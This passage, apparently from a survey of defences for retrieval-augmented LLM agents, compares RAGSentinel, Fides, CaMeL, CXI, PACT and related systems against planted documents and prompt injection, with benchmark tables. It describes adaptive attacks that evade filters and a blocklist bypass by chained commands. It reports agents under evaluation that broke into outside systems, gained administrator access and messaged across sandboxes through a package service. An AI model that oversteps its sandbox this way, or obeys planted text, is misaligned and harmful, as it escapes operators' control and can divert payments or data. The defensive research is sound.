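Without an attack, RAGDefender lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and had no measurable effect with the other models. For single-passage questions, it always splits the passages into two groups and removes at least one passage, even if nobody has planted any. This does little harm in a mild test like this one, where four of the five clean passages don't contain the answer. But in a well-kept finance collection, the contract, the invoice and the supplier record might all give the same account number in similar words. RAGDefender could then mistake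 their agreement for an attack and remove the three best documents.

Kim and colleagues also tried attacks designed to evade the method, with twice as many planted passages as clean ones on MS-MARCO. Attacks that made the planted passages less similar to one another succeeded up to 15% of the time. Attacks using synonyms reached 12%, those using new sentence structures 8%, and those mixing methods 13%. Planting several groups of passages, each with a different false answer, succeeded 18% of the time on Natural Questions with ten planted passages for every clean one. The team offers no formal guarantee, says results may become inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages, and leaves stronger adaptive attacks for later work.

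### RAGSentinel: removing the odd ones out

RAGSentinel (Quan et al., August 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption, that most of the retrieved passages are clean. It discards those that differ from the majority.

The comparison uses a second, smaller model, which the company chooses separately from the one that writes the answer. RAGSentinel gives this model the question alone and records its internal state, a long list of numbers h₀. It then gives it the question with each passage in turn and records hᵢ. The difference,

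δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

measures how passage i changes the model's state just before it would answer. RAGSentinel drops the numbers that hardly respond to any passage, shortens unusually large differences and subtracts the average, since all the passages share a topic. Write zᵢ for what remains.

It then finds the centre of the group. An ordinary average would be a poor choice, because one extreme value can drag it a long way. The average of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 100 is 21.2, but the median is 2. RAGSentinel uses the *geometric median*, which extends the idea to lists of numbers:

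c = the point x that minimises Σᵢ ‖x − zᵢ‖

Each passage gets a score based on how far its direction is from c and from its nearest neighbours. The answering model receives the closest half of the passages, five out of ten, except any that fall outside a cut-off that adjusts to the spread of the scores.

The next table gives results for two small models when one of ten retrieved passages was planted using the PoisonedRAG method. The three figures in each cell are for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

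| Model and defence | Correct answers, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 71% / 73% / 82% | 40% / 60% / 34% |
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 64% / 57% / 87% | 11% / 30% / 3% |
| Mistral-7B, RAGSentinel | 69% / 68% / 82% | 4% / 9% / 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 78% / 76% / 86% | 38% / 51% / 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RobustRAG | 67% / 55% / 79% | 6% / 23% / 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RAGSentinel | 71% / 61% / 72% | 3% / 6% / 5% |

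RAGSentinel stops most of these attacks on both models. Quan and colleagues say it keeps accuracy competitive, and point to Mistral-7B on MS-MARCO, where it doesn't lower accuracy. With Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers accuracy by 14 percentage points on the same questions and by 15 on HotpotQA. A company that is rarely attacked might lose more correct answers to the defence than to attacks.

Quan and colleagues prove that no planted passage reaches the answering model if planted passages make up fewer than half of those retrieved, the clean passages form a tight enough cluster, and every planted passage lies far enough from every clean one. The company can't check the last two conditions on a live question without already knowing which passages are planted. RobustRAG's guarantee is stronger because it requires only a limit on how many passages are bad, although RAGSentinel stopped more attacks in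 most of these tests.

In the experiments, an honest majority alone did not protect the answers, so the extra conditions matter. With one, two, three and four planted passages out of ten, average attack success across the three question sets was 6%, 12%, 22% and 36%. Accuracy fell from 68% with one planted passage to 44% with four.

One of the paper's own worked examples also doesn't meet the conditions. Asked at what age people can take money from an American retirement account, the system retrieved two planted passages that gave the age as 45. One of them scored 1.84, but two genuine lists of frequently asked questions scored 1.92 and 1.95, so RAGSentinel placed them further from the consensus than the forgery. The filter still worked because the five passages it kept were all much closer to the consensus. In another example, about which channel broadcast an episode with "Marry Me" in its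 title, the passage nearest the centre described an educational video about teenage love, so a passage can evidently be close to the centre without agreeing on the answer.

The adaptive tests were fairly gentle. For each question, the attacker generated 50 candidate texts, simulated parts of RAGSentinel and planted the candidate most likely to get past the filter. These attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time, depending on the method and the question set. The attacker had the advantage of running the simulation with BGE-M3, RAGSentinel's default second model, but planted only one passage and couldn't see what the filter did with it. Quan and colleagues leave open how well an attacker would do with direct access to query the second model. In Nasr and colleagues' attacks on other defences, the attacker adjusted after each failure, and those results are a reason not to treat 11% as an upper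 limit.

### Many documents from one actor

A vote counts passages, but the company wants to know how many independent sources agree. Suppose the supplier uploads six quotes with the false account number and the assistant retrieves them along with four genuine records. The false number wins 6 to 4. RAGSentinel would probably keep the forgeries too, because they are the majority. RAGDefender might remove them if they are alike enough, but it becomes less effective as the share of planted passages grows. In Kim and colleagues' tests with LLaMA-7B on HotpotQA, attack success rose from 8% with equal numbers of planted and clean passages to 82% with a hundred planted for every clean one.

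The company can instead give each source a single vote. If the ingestion program records which account uploaded each file, the assistant can group all the supplier's documents and take one answer from the group. The six quotes then count once, and the assistant picks the genuine number if at least two other sources give it.

Whether agreement among several sources protects an answer depends on knowing who is behind each source. Inside a company, a login usually identifies that person, unless someone steals several accounts. On the open web, one person can register many domains and publish a different-looking page on each. Treating each website as a separate source would give that person one vote for every domain they can afford.

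Honest sources may also depend on one another. Suppose seven passages give the right account number, but four come from one wiki and the other three from separate systems. An intruder who gets into the wiki can change four votes, which turns 7 to 1 into 3 to 5. The bound of two replacements is still correct, but a single break-in has made four replacements. If the finance record, the invoice and the contract all copied the number from the same form, an error on the form appears in all three, and their agreement is no evidence that the number is right.

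Lu and colleagues' ToxicRAG documents include invented endorsements from institutions, which make a single passage look like agreement among several sources. A model that reads such a passage alongside genuine ones may count each endorsement as independent confirmation, but RobustRAG gives the document only one vote, regardless of how many institutions it names.

### When few sources know the answer, or most are out of date

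If only one clean passage contains the answer, then h = 1 and w = 0, and the bound allows no replacements. It also allows none when two passages contain the answer, since one replacement makes the vote 1 to 1. At least three passages must contain the right answer to guarantee it against one bad passage. Most questions in Zhang and colleagues' sample had fewer than three, so a vote over the five retrieved passages could not have certified their answers against even one planted text.

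Often only one source can answer a business question. When a supplier really does change banks, for example, the finance department may be the only source that knows. Voting is the wrong way to establish such a fact, and looking it up in the tightly controlled finance records is safer.

An honest majority can also be wrong. If the company raises its spending limit but six of seven documents still give the old figure, that figure wins the vote 6 to 1 without any attacker. The free riding in Varian's title could make this worse, since he warns that people who share the benefits of a reliable system may put too little effort into it. A department whose document is one of seven on the same subject has little reason to keep it current, because the vote usually comes out right without it. As more departments let their documents go stale, nobody sees a wrong answer until the up-to-date documents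 have lost their majority.

Giving newer documents more weight would correct the answer about the spending limit, but it would also help attackers. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both present their false answer as a recent correction, and an attacker can put any date in the text. The assistant should take dates from the company's own record of when it approved each version. Better still, the company can remove old versions from the index so that they aren't counted.

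### Questions that need several documents

Suppose an employee asks whether the assistant may order the forty chairs from this supplier. One policy gives the spending limit, another lists the approved suppliers, and the quote gives the price. A model that reads only one of these documents can't answer, so having it answer from each one separately produces guesses or blanks. HotpotQA's questions also require combining documents, which probably explains why RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy there from 73% to 57% with no attack, even though it raised accuracy on MS-MARCO.

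Reading passages in larger groups helps the model combine facts but leaves fewer votes. Suppose ten passages all support the right answer. If the model reads them one at a time, the right answer still wins the vote after four are replaced with bad ones. If it reads them in pairs, there are only five votes and each bad passage can spoil a whole pair, so the right answer is safe against only two replacements. If it reads all ten together, a single bad passage can spoil the answer, just as it could without voting.

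The assistant could instead split the question into parts (the spending limit, whether the supplier is approved, and the price) and take a vote among the sources on each. This works if several sources cover every part. But the order is allowed only if all the answers are right, so the decision is only as reliable as the part with the weakest support. In this case that part is the price, which appears only in the supplier's own quote.

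### What a certificate covers

A certificate for m = 2 means that the answer to this question stays the same if at most two of the passages are bad. That limit is an assumption, which the company has to justify from what it knows about who can write to the corpus. Voting therefore works best on a corpus that the company already controls.

The certificate also applies to one question at a time. Xu and colleagues classify RobustRAG as a defence for questions the attacker has fixed in advance. They count only two of the 56 defence papers they reviewed as addressing attacks on a broader target, such as every question about a topic, although almost half of the attack papers study such attacks. An attacker who plants three documents on each of a hundred subjects may lose the vote on most subjects but still win on those with few genuine documents.

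RobustRAG's guarantee covers the wording of an answer, but not what a model does while producing it. If the model that reads each passage can also send email, a planted instruction needs to work only once, because the email goes out before the vote and can't be recalled. The company can prevent this by giving the models that read passages no tools, but another part of the assistant must still act on the winning answer. A certified account number establishes where a supplier's money should go, but whether the assistant may send any depends on who asked and what the company allows.

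## Can rules outside the model stop untrusted content from causing actions?

When the purchasing assistant's model outputs a request to send an email, the email isn't sent until the application carries out the request. The application can first check the request against the company's rules and refuse it, whatever is in the model's context. A *reference monitor* is a small trusted program that makes this check before every action. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) repeats the classic requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, no action can bypass it, and it is small enough to verify completely. A prompt instruction to obey the rules meets none of these requirements, because later text can override it.

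*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, which might request anything. The company then has to trust the monitor, the rules and the computer they run on, but it needs no assumptions about the model. A forbidden request fails whether it results from planted text, a mistake or an aim the model picked up in training. Rules are also easier to tighten safely. If the company only removes a permission, everything the old rules blocked stays blocked, but it can't be as sure that a retrained model still resists last year's attacks.

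The monitor can only apply rules to facts it has, such as which tool the model has requested, who the recipient is and where each piece of text came from, so it can't determine whether ordering chairs is a good idea.

### Removing one of three abilities

The simplest rules apply to the whole agent before it does anything. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) repeats his warning about EchoLeak against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft. The purchasing assistant has all three because it can read other suppliers' quotes, opens the supplier's PDF and sends email. The company could limit it to drafting orders that an employee then sends.

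Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) covers more kinds of harm than Willison's rule, which concerns stolen data. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. For example, an assistant that reads suppliers' PDFs and can pay from the company's account has all three properties, even if it can't send messages. Willison's rule doesn't cover the risk that this assistant pays the wrong account.

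A company can check whether an agent follows either rule by looking at a list of its tools, but both rules exclude much useful work. They also don't prevent all harm. An agent that only reads web pages and writes prices to a shared log has two of Meta's three properties, but a planted page could still make it fill the log with false prices. More detailed designs control how untrusted text can affect each action, so an agent can keep all three properties.

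### Two models and a fixed plan

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes the *dual-model pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. It divides the work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them.

When a tool returns the supplier's PDF, for example, the code stores it under a name such as `#quote` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can have the quarantined model summarise `#quote`, which produces `#summary`, and then request an email containing `#summary`. The code replaces the name with the text just before sending the email. The hidden line in the PDF may well hijack the quarantined model, but that model can only return text.

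Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built on this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Later papers describe how it works:

1. The planning model receives the trusted request and writes a complete program before it has read any data, according to Zhou and colleagues.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as enforcing the policy while it does so.
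3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model without tools extracts it. As Kolluri and colleagues explain, the result goes into a variable whose contents the planning model can't see.

The planning model finishes the program before anything opens the PDF, so text planted in the PDF can't add a step. The same is true in SPA, the system that keeps labels between sessions.

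The fixed program also limits what the assistant can do for its own user. The plan can use a document's contents but can't change in response to them, so if the quote turns out to require a separate delivery form, the planning model can't read about the form and add a step to complete it.

### How Fides tracks trust

Fides, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues published in 2025, lets the model choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Every message carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The operator's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted and public. Each tool labels what it returns, field by field if necessary, so an email's sender can be trusted even if its body isn't. The whole context also has a label, the join of its messages' labels, so one untrusted message makes all of it untrusted.

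To avoid this, Fides compares the label of each field with the label of the context before the model sees the field. If the field would make the context less trusted or more secret, Fides stores it in a hidden variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model reads everything else normally, so it keeps more useful information than if Fides hid every result.

The model can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading it. It can also query a quarantined model about the variable, and Fides stores the answer in another variable. Or it can read the variable itself, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

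Fides checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. One basic rule allows a consequential action only if the model chose it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted. Another allows data to be sent only if every recipient has permission to read it. A company can set different requirements for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted email address but allowing untrusted text in the body.

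Fides can also record how much information an answer can carry, from one bit for a yes-or-no answer to a whole set of instructions for free text. A policy can then allow a yes or no based on untrusted text but block a sentence from the same source.

### The purchasing assistant under Fides

Suppose the company labels its instructions, the employee's request and the internal policies as trusted, and the PDF and the web page as untrusted. The assistant could then order the chairs like this:

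| Step | What the planning model sees | Context label |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the instructions and request | The full text | Trusted |
| Look up the policies | The spending limit and approved suppliers | Trusted |
| Fetch the PDF and the web page | `#quote` and `#page` | Trusted |
| Have the quarantined model check the price, allowing only yes or no | `#price_ok` | Trusted |
| Open `#price_ok` | "Yes" | Untrusted, one bit |
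| Have the quarantined model extract the order details | `#order` | Untrusted, one bit |
| Request an email to the approved supplier containing `#order` | The monitor's decision | Untrusted, one bit |

The monitor allows the email if the policy accepts one bit of untrusted influence on the decision to order, requires the address to come from the trusted list, and permits untrusted text in the body. The order can then go through because the policy requires less trust in the body than in the address. Under the plain minimum rule, the order would still have the web page's trust level, which is too low.

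The instruction to mail out the other quotes does nothing, because only the quarantined model reads it. But text in the PDF could cause that model to answer "yes" even though the price is over the limit. The supplier could then win an order it shouldn't have, though it couldn't redirect the email or obtain another supplier's quote. If the company won't accept that risk, it can require a person to check the price.

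Rules that allow small answers also need to limit how many the model can get. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 1,024 possibilities, so if the model asks many questions about one hostile document, the document's writer could steer the assistant quite precisely.

### When the plan depends on the data

Costa and colleagues define the tasks that these designs handle well. Let A(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is d. The task is *data-independent* if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

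⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

A task is *data-independent* if one sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains, and *data-dependent* otherwise. Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent because it always takes the same two tool calls. Sending a summary of them is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because only some inboxes require a call to the calendar.

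Data-dependent tasks are difficult because the planner needs information from the text before it can choose an action, and an attacker may have written the text. For the meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no. Choosing from a short menu, such as schedule a meeting, forward the email or send an out-of-office reply, covers somewhat more tasks. But if the user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list that arrived by email, the planner needs the full instructions. A rule based only on labels can't separate the instructions the user wants followed from those an attacker added to the same list.

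### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo's lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on CaMeL. The version of AgentDojo that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker tasks. It combines each user task with every attacker task from the same simulated environment and plants the attacker's text where the agent is likely to read it. A program then checks whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. About a fifth of the user tasks are data-dependent, ranging from 5% in the office environment to 44% in banking.

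With GPT-4o and no policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks. Fides carried out 21, because the model could still open a hidden variable and follow the instructions it found there. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks on either agent, though AgentDojo's own scorer reported three against Fides. Their count excludes blocked actions that the scorer marked as successes, as well as attacks that used an action the policy allowed or only changed some text, so it shows only that no attack broke the policy.

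The team also had nearly ideal labels, since they marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company has to decide which fields are dangerous without knowing which ones attackers will target.

The next table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
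| Ordinary agent with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Fides, checks off | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| Fides, checks on | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Task completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each environment, fell from about 82% for the unprotected agent to 52% for Fides with checks. The paper's summary reports a much smaller loss of 6.3%, but that figure is for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with the checks off. For GPT-4o with the checks off, the average loss was 23.7 percentage points. The stronger model did help, and with the checks on, Fides with o1 completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules.

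Many of GPT-4o's failures were intended. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the agent lost permission to make the payment once it read the file. GPT-4o also failed some tasks because it confused variable names, and it failed one Slack task because it asked for a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted. A better planner could fix these mistakes, but completing the banking tasks would require a different policy or someone to vouch for the file.

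Costa and colleagues also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of the AgentDojo tests, because they found them unnecessary for most of the suite. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the one-bit rule would work in the purchasing example.

### Does the cost shrink with newer systems?

Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also built Fides, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much usefulness agents lose to security. In real use, an agent without these checks often has to ask a person before each consequential action, but AgentDojo gives it full credit for finishing a task regardless of these interruptions. The team therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without needing any approval.

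On this measure, with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24% of tasks and Fides completed 50%. A newer version called Prudentia completed 59%. Prudentia gives the planning model a description of the labels and rules in advance, and requires a justification before the model opens a hidden variable. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 37 for Fides, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%).

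The researchers also tried Prudentia on WASP, a set of browsing tests on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the user wanted only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything a stranger wrote. The result shows that an agent can be protected on data-independent tasks without completing fewer of them. It doesn't predict how well Prudentia would handle tasks like paying invoices, where the agent has to act on what it reads.

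Zhou and colleagues tested CaMeL with models from 2026, alongside their own system, ELBA. An ELBA agent writes short programs in Haskell, a language whose types specify what a program may do. A checker rejects any program that uses an operation the developer hasn't allowed. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA can read a result and then write another program. A separate library lowers the agent's privileges when the agent reads untrusted data.

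The table shows how many of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks each system completed when there was no attack. Each range covers results from Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4.

| System | Policies on | Policies off |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 4–6 | 13–17 |
| ELBA | 8–10 | 14–18 |

Policies still reduced task completion on newer models. With policies on, CaMeL completed fewer than a third of the tasks on every model, and ELBA completed fewer than half. Zhou and colleagues designed one of the two systems and ran both, so an independent comparison might give different results. The Slack suite is also a hard case, since 43% of its tasks are data-dependent.

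AgentDojo's standard attacks all failed against these models even with policies off, so the researchers couldn't use them to test whether the policies helped. Instead, they simulated the worst case. Whenever part of an ELBA agent read a planted instruction, they deleted that part's real task and gave it only the attacker's text. Depending on the model, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, but none of the 2,940 succeeded with them. This is much stronger evidence than the standard attacks could provide, because the simulation assumes that planted text has already fooled the model. Under the same attacks, ELBA completed 40% to 48% of user tasks with policies on and 67% to 76% with them off.

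### Proving a limit on actions and measuring the answers

*Composable Trust for Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Shkolnikov, makes separate claims about what a system does and what it says. It ranks four channels from most to least trusted: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and web content. The paper's monitor takes the task from the highest-ranked channel present. Under the minimum rule, anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest rank among them, and only a separate token that no text can forge can raise a rank. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it rank high enough.

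With a fixed set of ranks, a program can test every combination up to a given number of inputs. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations and found none in which a low-ranked input changed the task or authorised an action. The result extends to any number of inputs, because adding an input can never raise the minimum rank. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it does assume that the operator labels each channel correctly and that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the program that carries out its decisions.

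The proof doesn't cover the text of the answer, because a model still writes it after reading the untrusted material. Two softer defences are meant to protect the answer. The model first rewrites each lower-ranked text as plain facts with the commands removed. The application then puts each rewritten text between random markers with a label giving its rank, much like spotlighting.

Shkolnikov tested this on one open model, Gemma 4 26B, with attacks he hadn't used to tune the prompts. The system resisted 94% of attacks, up from 27%, and 89% of attacks with wording borrowed from AgentDojo, up from 3%. With no attack, it completed 73% of 30 ordinary tasks well, down from 77%. One attack that still worked made the model write a haiku about two characters when the operator had asked for a summary of their relationship.

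A second model then wrote new attacks aimed at the defence, with up to ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios. In the most successful versions of this test, the system resisted the attacks in 87% of scenarios and failed in about four of the 30. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95%. The same person designed the defence, the attacks and the test set. Nasr and colleagues used far more attempts when they broke other defences.

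The figures also depend on what counts as a successful attack. The 27% and 94% come from a judge model that counted an attack as successful only if the answer followed the planted instruction. A simple search for the attacker's chosen word gave 25% and 85%, partly because it also counted answers that quoted the word while refusing.

Shkolnikov reports that none of the attacks led to a forbidden action. The direct test covered only eight scenarios and checked their labels without running a model, so the claim depends on the proof. Other researchers can check the proof, but they would still need to test whether a working product enforces the rules the proof describes.

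### Wrong rules and unchecked routes

A monitor enforces rules as they are written, which may not be what the company intended. To enforce "Don't share confidential data with outsiders," it needs definitions of which data is confidential and who counts as an outsider. A supplier, for example, must see its own order but should not see its competitors' quotes. The right permissions also change with each request. A phone app usually does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent's job depends on what the user asks it to do.

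A company could have a language model write the rules for each new task or judge each action. That would save a lot of work, but the model might misunderstand the request or be manipulated by planted text, and the monitor would then enforce a bad rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an unsolved problem.

Some of the assumptions behind the rules may also be false. Fides, Prudentia and CaMeL all assume that the tools are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover malicious tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues also allow some information to escape through the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant orders only when a price is below the spending limit, a supplier that receives an order learns that the limit is above its price. Blocking such leaks completely would prevent too many ordinary tasks.

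A rule can't stop an action that avoids the check. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault reported in Claude Code in March 2026. The program checked commands against a list of forbidden ones, but when a user or agent joined several commands, it checked only the first. They also note that an agent barred from reading a file with one command may still be able to read it with a line of Python. ELBA avoids both problems by giving the agent no way to express a forbidden operation, but the developer still has to build every allowed operation correctly.

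A larger failure occurred in 2026 during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes and restricted their direct network connections. But they could all use a service for fetching software packages, which would also make other internet requests for them. The agents also used this service to pass messages between sandboxes.

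The paper attributes this failure to identifiable holes in the restrictions: the package service made requests that no rule checked, and it let supposedly isolated agents share data. It gives this explanation in reply to people who conclude from such incidents that a capable enough model will escape any restrictions. The explanation is fair, but finding every such hole in advance is much harder than explaining one afterwards. A model that searches for holes makes this harder still, because it can use any one the company misses.

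### When the answer itself is false

Suppose an employee asks the assistant which bank account the chair supplier uses. The assistant reads the PDF and gives the forged number, and the employee pays the attacker from the company's banking site. The assistant has taken no forbidden action. In the version of Fides that Costa and colleagues describe, the monitor doesn't check answers to the user, because the policy classifies them as inconsequential.

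The same problem can affect text inside an action that the monitor allows. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The assistant still sends the message to the right colleague, as the user asked, but with nothing useful in it. The company could allow only trusted text in outgoing messages, but then the assistant could never send a summary of an outsider's email.

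The application can at least label each claim with its source. In Shkolnikov's tests, the system credited a fact to the web page it came from in 23 of 25 cases, and when a document and a web page disagreed, it followed the document in all 40 cases. There were too few cases with planted false facts to tell whether the defence helped against them. An employee who sees that the account number comes only from the supplier's PDF can still pay, but has a reason to check the number against the signed contract first.

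## When may untrusted content be given authority, and who decides?

The purchasing assistant can't order forty chairs without relying on the supplier's PDF, which contains the price and the delivery address the supplier has on file. If nothing in the PDF may affect an order, the PDF can do no harm, but an employee has to write every order by hand. If one click makes the whole PDF trusted, the assistant can complete the order, but it can also act on the hidden line. A useful endorsement has to cover the price and exclude the hidden line.

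An application can give untrusted content authority in three ways while the agent is working. It can extract one narrow value, such as a number, and discard the rest of the text. It can have trusted code check a value and approve it for a single purpose. Or it can ask a person to decide.

### How much influence fits in a date?

Suppose a quarantined model reads the PDF, and ordinary code accepts its answer only if the answer has the right form. An attacker who controls the answer can then choose only among the N answers that the code accepts, which gives at most

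influence = log₂ N bits

| What the code accepts | Possible answers | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A delivery date in the next 365 days | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A price in whole dollars, up to $10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| An eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |
| A summary of 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | About 3,300 bits |

A 200-token summary has room for an instruction to mail out the other quotes, but a date doesn't. The protection comes from the code that rejects everything except a date. Telling the model to reply with a date wouldn't be enough, because planted text may have hijacked it.

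Narrow values make it hard for an attacker to take over the agent, but the attacker can still supply a false value in the right form. The number of bits in a value is a poor guide to the damage it can do. An account number carries less than a hundredth of the information the summary can carry, yet a false one can divert the whole payment.

Checking the value against information the company already has reduces that second risk. If the company has four offices, the code can accept a delivery address only if it matches one of them. An attacker can then choose only among four addresses, or two bits of information, and the worst result is a delivery to the wrong office. The code could also accept an account number only if it matches the one in the finance records, but then the assistant could take the number from those records and wouldn't need the one in the PDF.

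### A file path that may fill one field

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that releases each checked value for one destination only. In the main example, a coding agent has to repair the file that made an automatic test fail. It needs the file's path from the test log, but outsiders can influence what appears there. The log might also contain the word "approved" or the name of a tool that changes the live database.

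The model proposes the path it found. At this point the path is still untrusted, because extracting a value doesn't change who wrote it. Trusted code then puts the path into a standard form and checks that it lies inside the project and within the policy. If so, the code issues a *typed release*, which records the value, its type, its source and the one field it may fill. Santos-Grueiro calls this step declassification, but since it raises trust and doesn't lower secrecy, it is a form of endorsement. With W for text an outsider can write, D for a typed release and X for a protected field, the rule is

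W may reach X only by the route W → D → X, where D names that X

So the path may fill the field `file_path`, but it can't determine the tool or the operation, or count as an approval. The word "approved" in the log can't fill the approval field either, because that field accepts only a reference to an approval in trusted records. The agent may still quote the log in a comment as evidence. If another agent later reads the comment, CXI treats the quotation as untrusted again.

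A repair can be unsafe even when its path is correct, because the model wrote the file's new contents after reading the log, and those contents can change what the program does. CXI therefore computes the exact change to the project, including which files change and from which version, and trusted checks accept or reject it. For example, they reject a repair that switches off the tests or writes secret keys into a file. An approval covers only the version of the project that was checked, even if someone applies the same repair to another version.

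CXI also controls whether the action happens at all. Suppose a supplier's confirmation page contains the words "order not received, please resubmit". The assistant could place a second order for forty chairs in which every field is right. Under CXI, each action needs a permit, and a ledger marks the permit as spent before the action runs. The system ties the fields, the effect and the permit to one record of the exact action, called a manifest. For a manifest m, the guarantee has the form

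Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

which means that the gate lets an action through only if all three kinds of authority are present for that same action.

### 231 safe completions and no escapes

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding episodes. In 231 of them (58%), the agent completed the task safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the model's output was malformed and 61 because no check had authorised the change. In the other 35, the agent made an authorised change that didn't complete the task. None of the 400 episodes had an *escape*, the paper's term for an action that runs without the authority it needs.

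A second test recorded 199 safe completions in 720 AgentDojo episodes. The episodes covered six test conditions, only some of which used the full gate, so 199 in 720 isn't CXI's completion rate. Under the conditions that used the full gate, 204 actions ran and none was an escape. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), zero in 204 is compatible with a true escape rate of up to about 1.5%, if the trials are independent and typical.

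The definition of an escape limits these results more than the sample size does. The policy determines which actions count as unauthorised, and the gate exists to refuse those actions. Zero escapes is therefore good evidence that the software enforced its policy, but not that the policy was right. An audit of the policies for 24 kinds of action, with 149 fields in total, found 18 problems, nine of them serious. The problems included approvals in ordinary language and releases with no stated destination. Santos-Grueiro reports that no blocking problem remained in the final versions, and says that policies written by other people would need their own review. The system's designer made these mistakes, so an ordinary company will probably make some too.

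The experiments show why the gate is needed. In 300 adversarial cases that offered open-weight models an unauthorised choice, the models took it 196 times. An instruction explaining the rules cut this to 67, while the gate stopped every unauthorised choice.

An authorised action can still be done badly. In a separate check of 40 tasks that had passed the gate, 29 met every quality test without further review. The other 11 had ordinary faults, such as a repair without a test.

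### Judging each argument by what it does

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), published two months before CXI, describes a system called PACT that also checks the parts of an action separately. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient.

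PACT gives each argument of a tool one of six roles. A *target* is a recipient, web address or other destination. A *command* is something a computer will execute, a *credential* is a secret such as a password, and *content* is text that the action merely carries. A *selector* picks out an object, and a *control* changes how the tool behaves. Each role requires a minimum level of trust. PACT still applies the low-water-mark rule, but to each argument separately.

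A short argument shows why this matters. Use the purchasing company's scale, on which the employee's request has level 3 and a web page level 0. Now compare the email the user wanted with one that an attacker has redirected:

wanted: min(recipient 3, body 0) = 0
redirected: min(recipient 0, body 0) = 0

A monitor that checks only the minimum level for the whole call can't distinguish the useful email from the stolen one, so it must either block both or allow both. PACT allows the useful email because its recipient has level 3, and blocks the stolen one because its recipient has level 0.

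Fan and colleagues say that Fides and CaMeL have this flaw. That is at best half right about Fides, whose policies can already treat each argument separately. Fides also checks whether the decision to call the tool came from a trusted context, and PACT doesn't. If planted text persuades the agent to call a dangerous tool using only trusted values, PACT allows the call, and Fan and colleagues place such attacks outside their guarantee. Some of PACT's extra usefulness may come from omitting this check. CXI's permits are meant to close the gap.

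Fan and colleagues ran PACT on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with five models. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 21% | 11% | 19% |
| Qwen-plus | 61% | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen-max | 46% | 30% | 38% |
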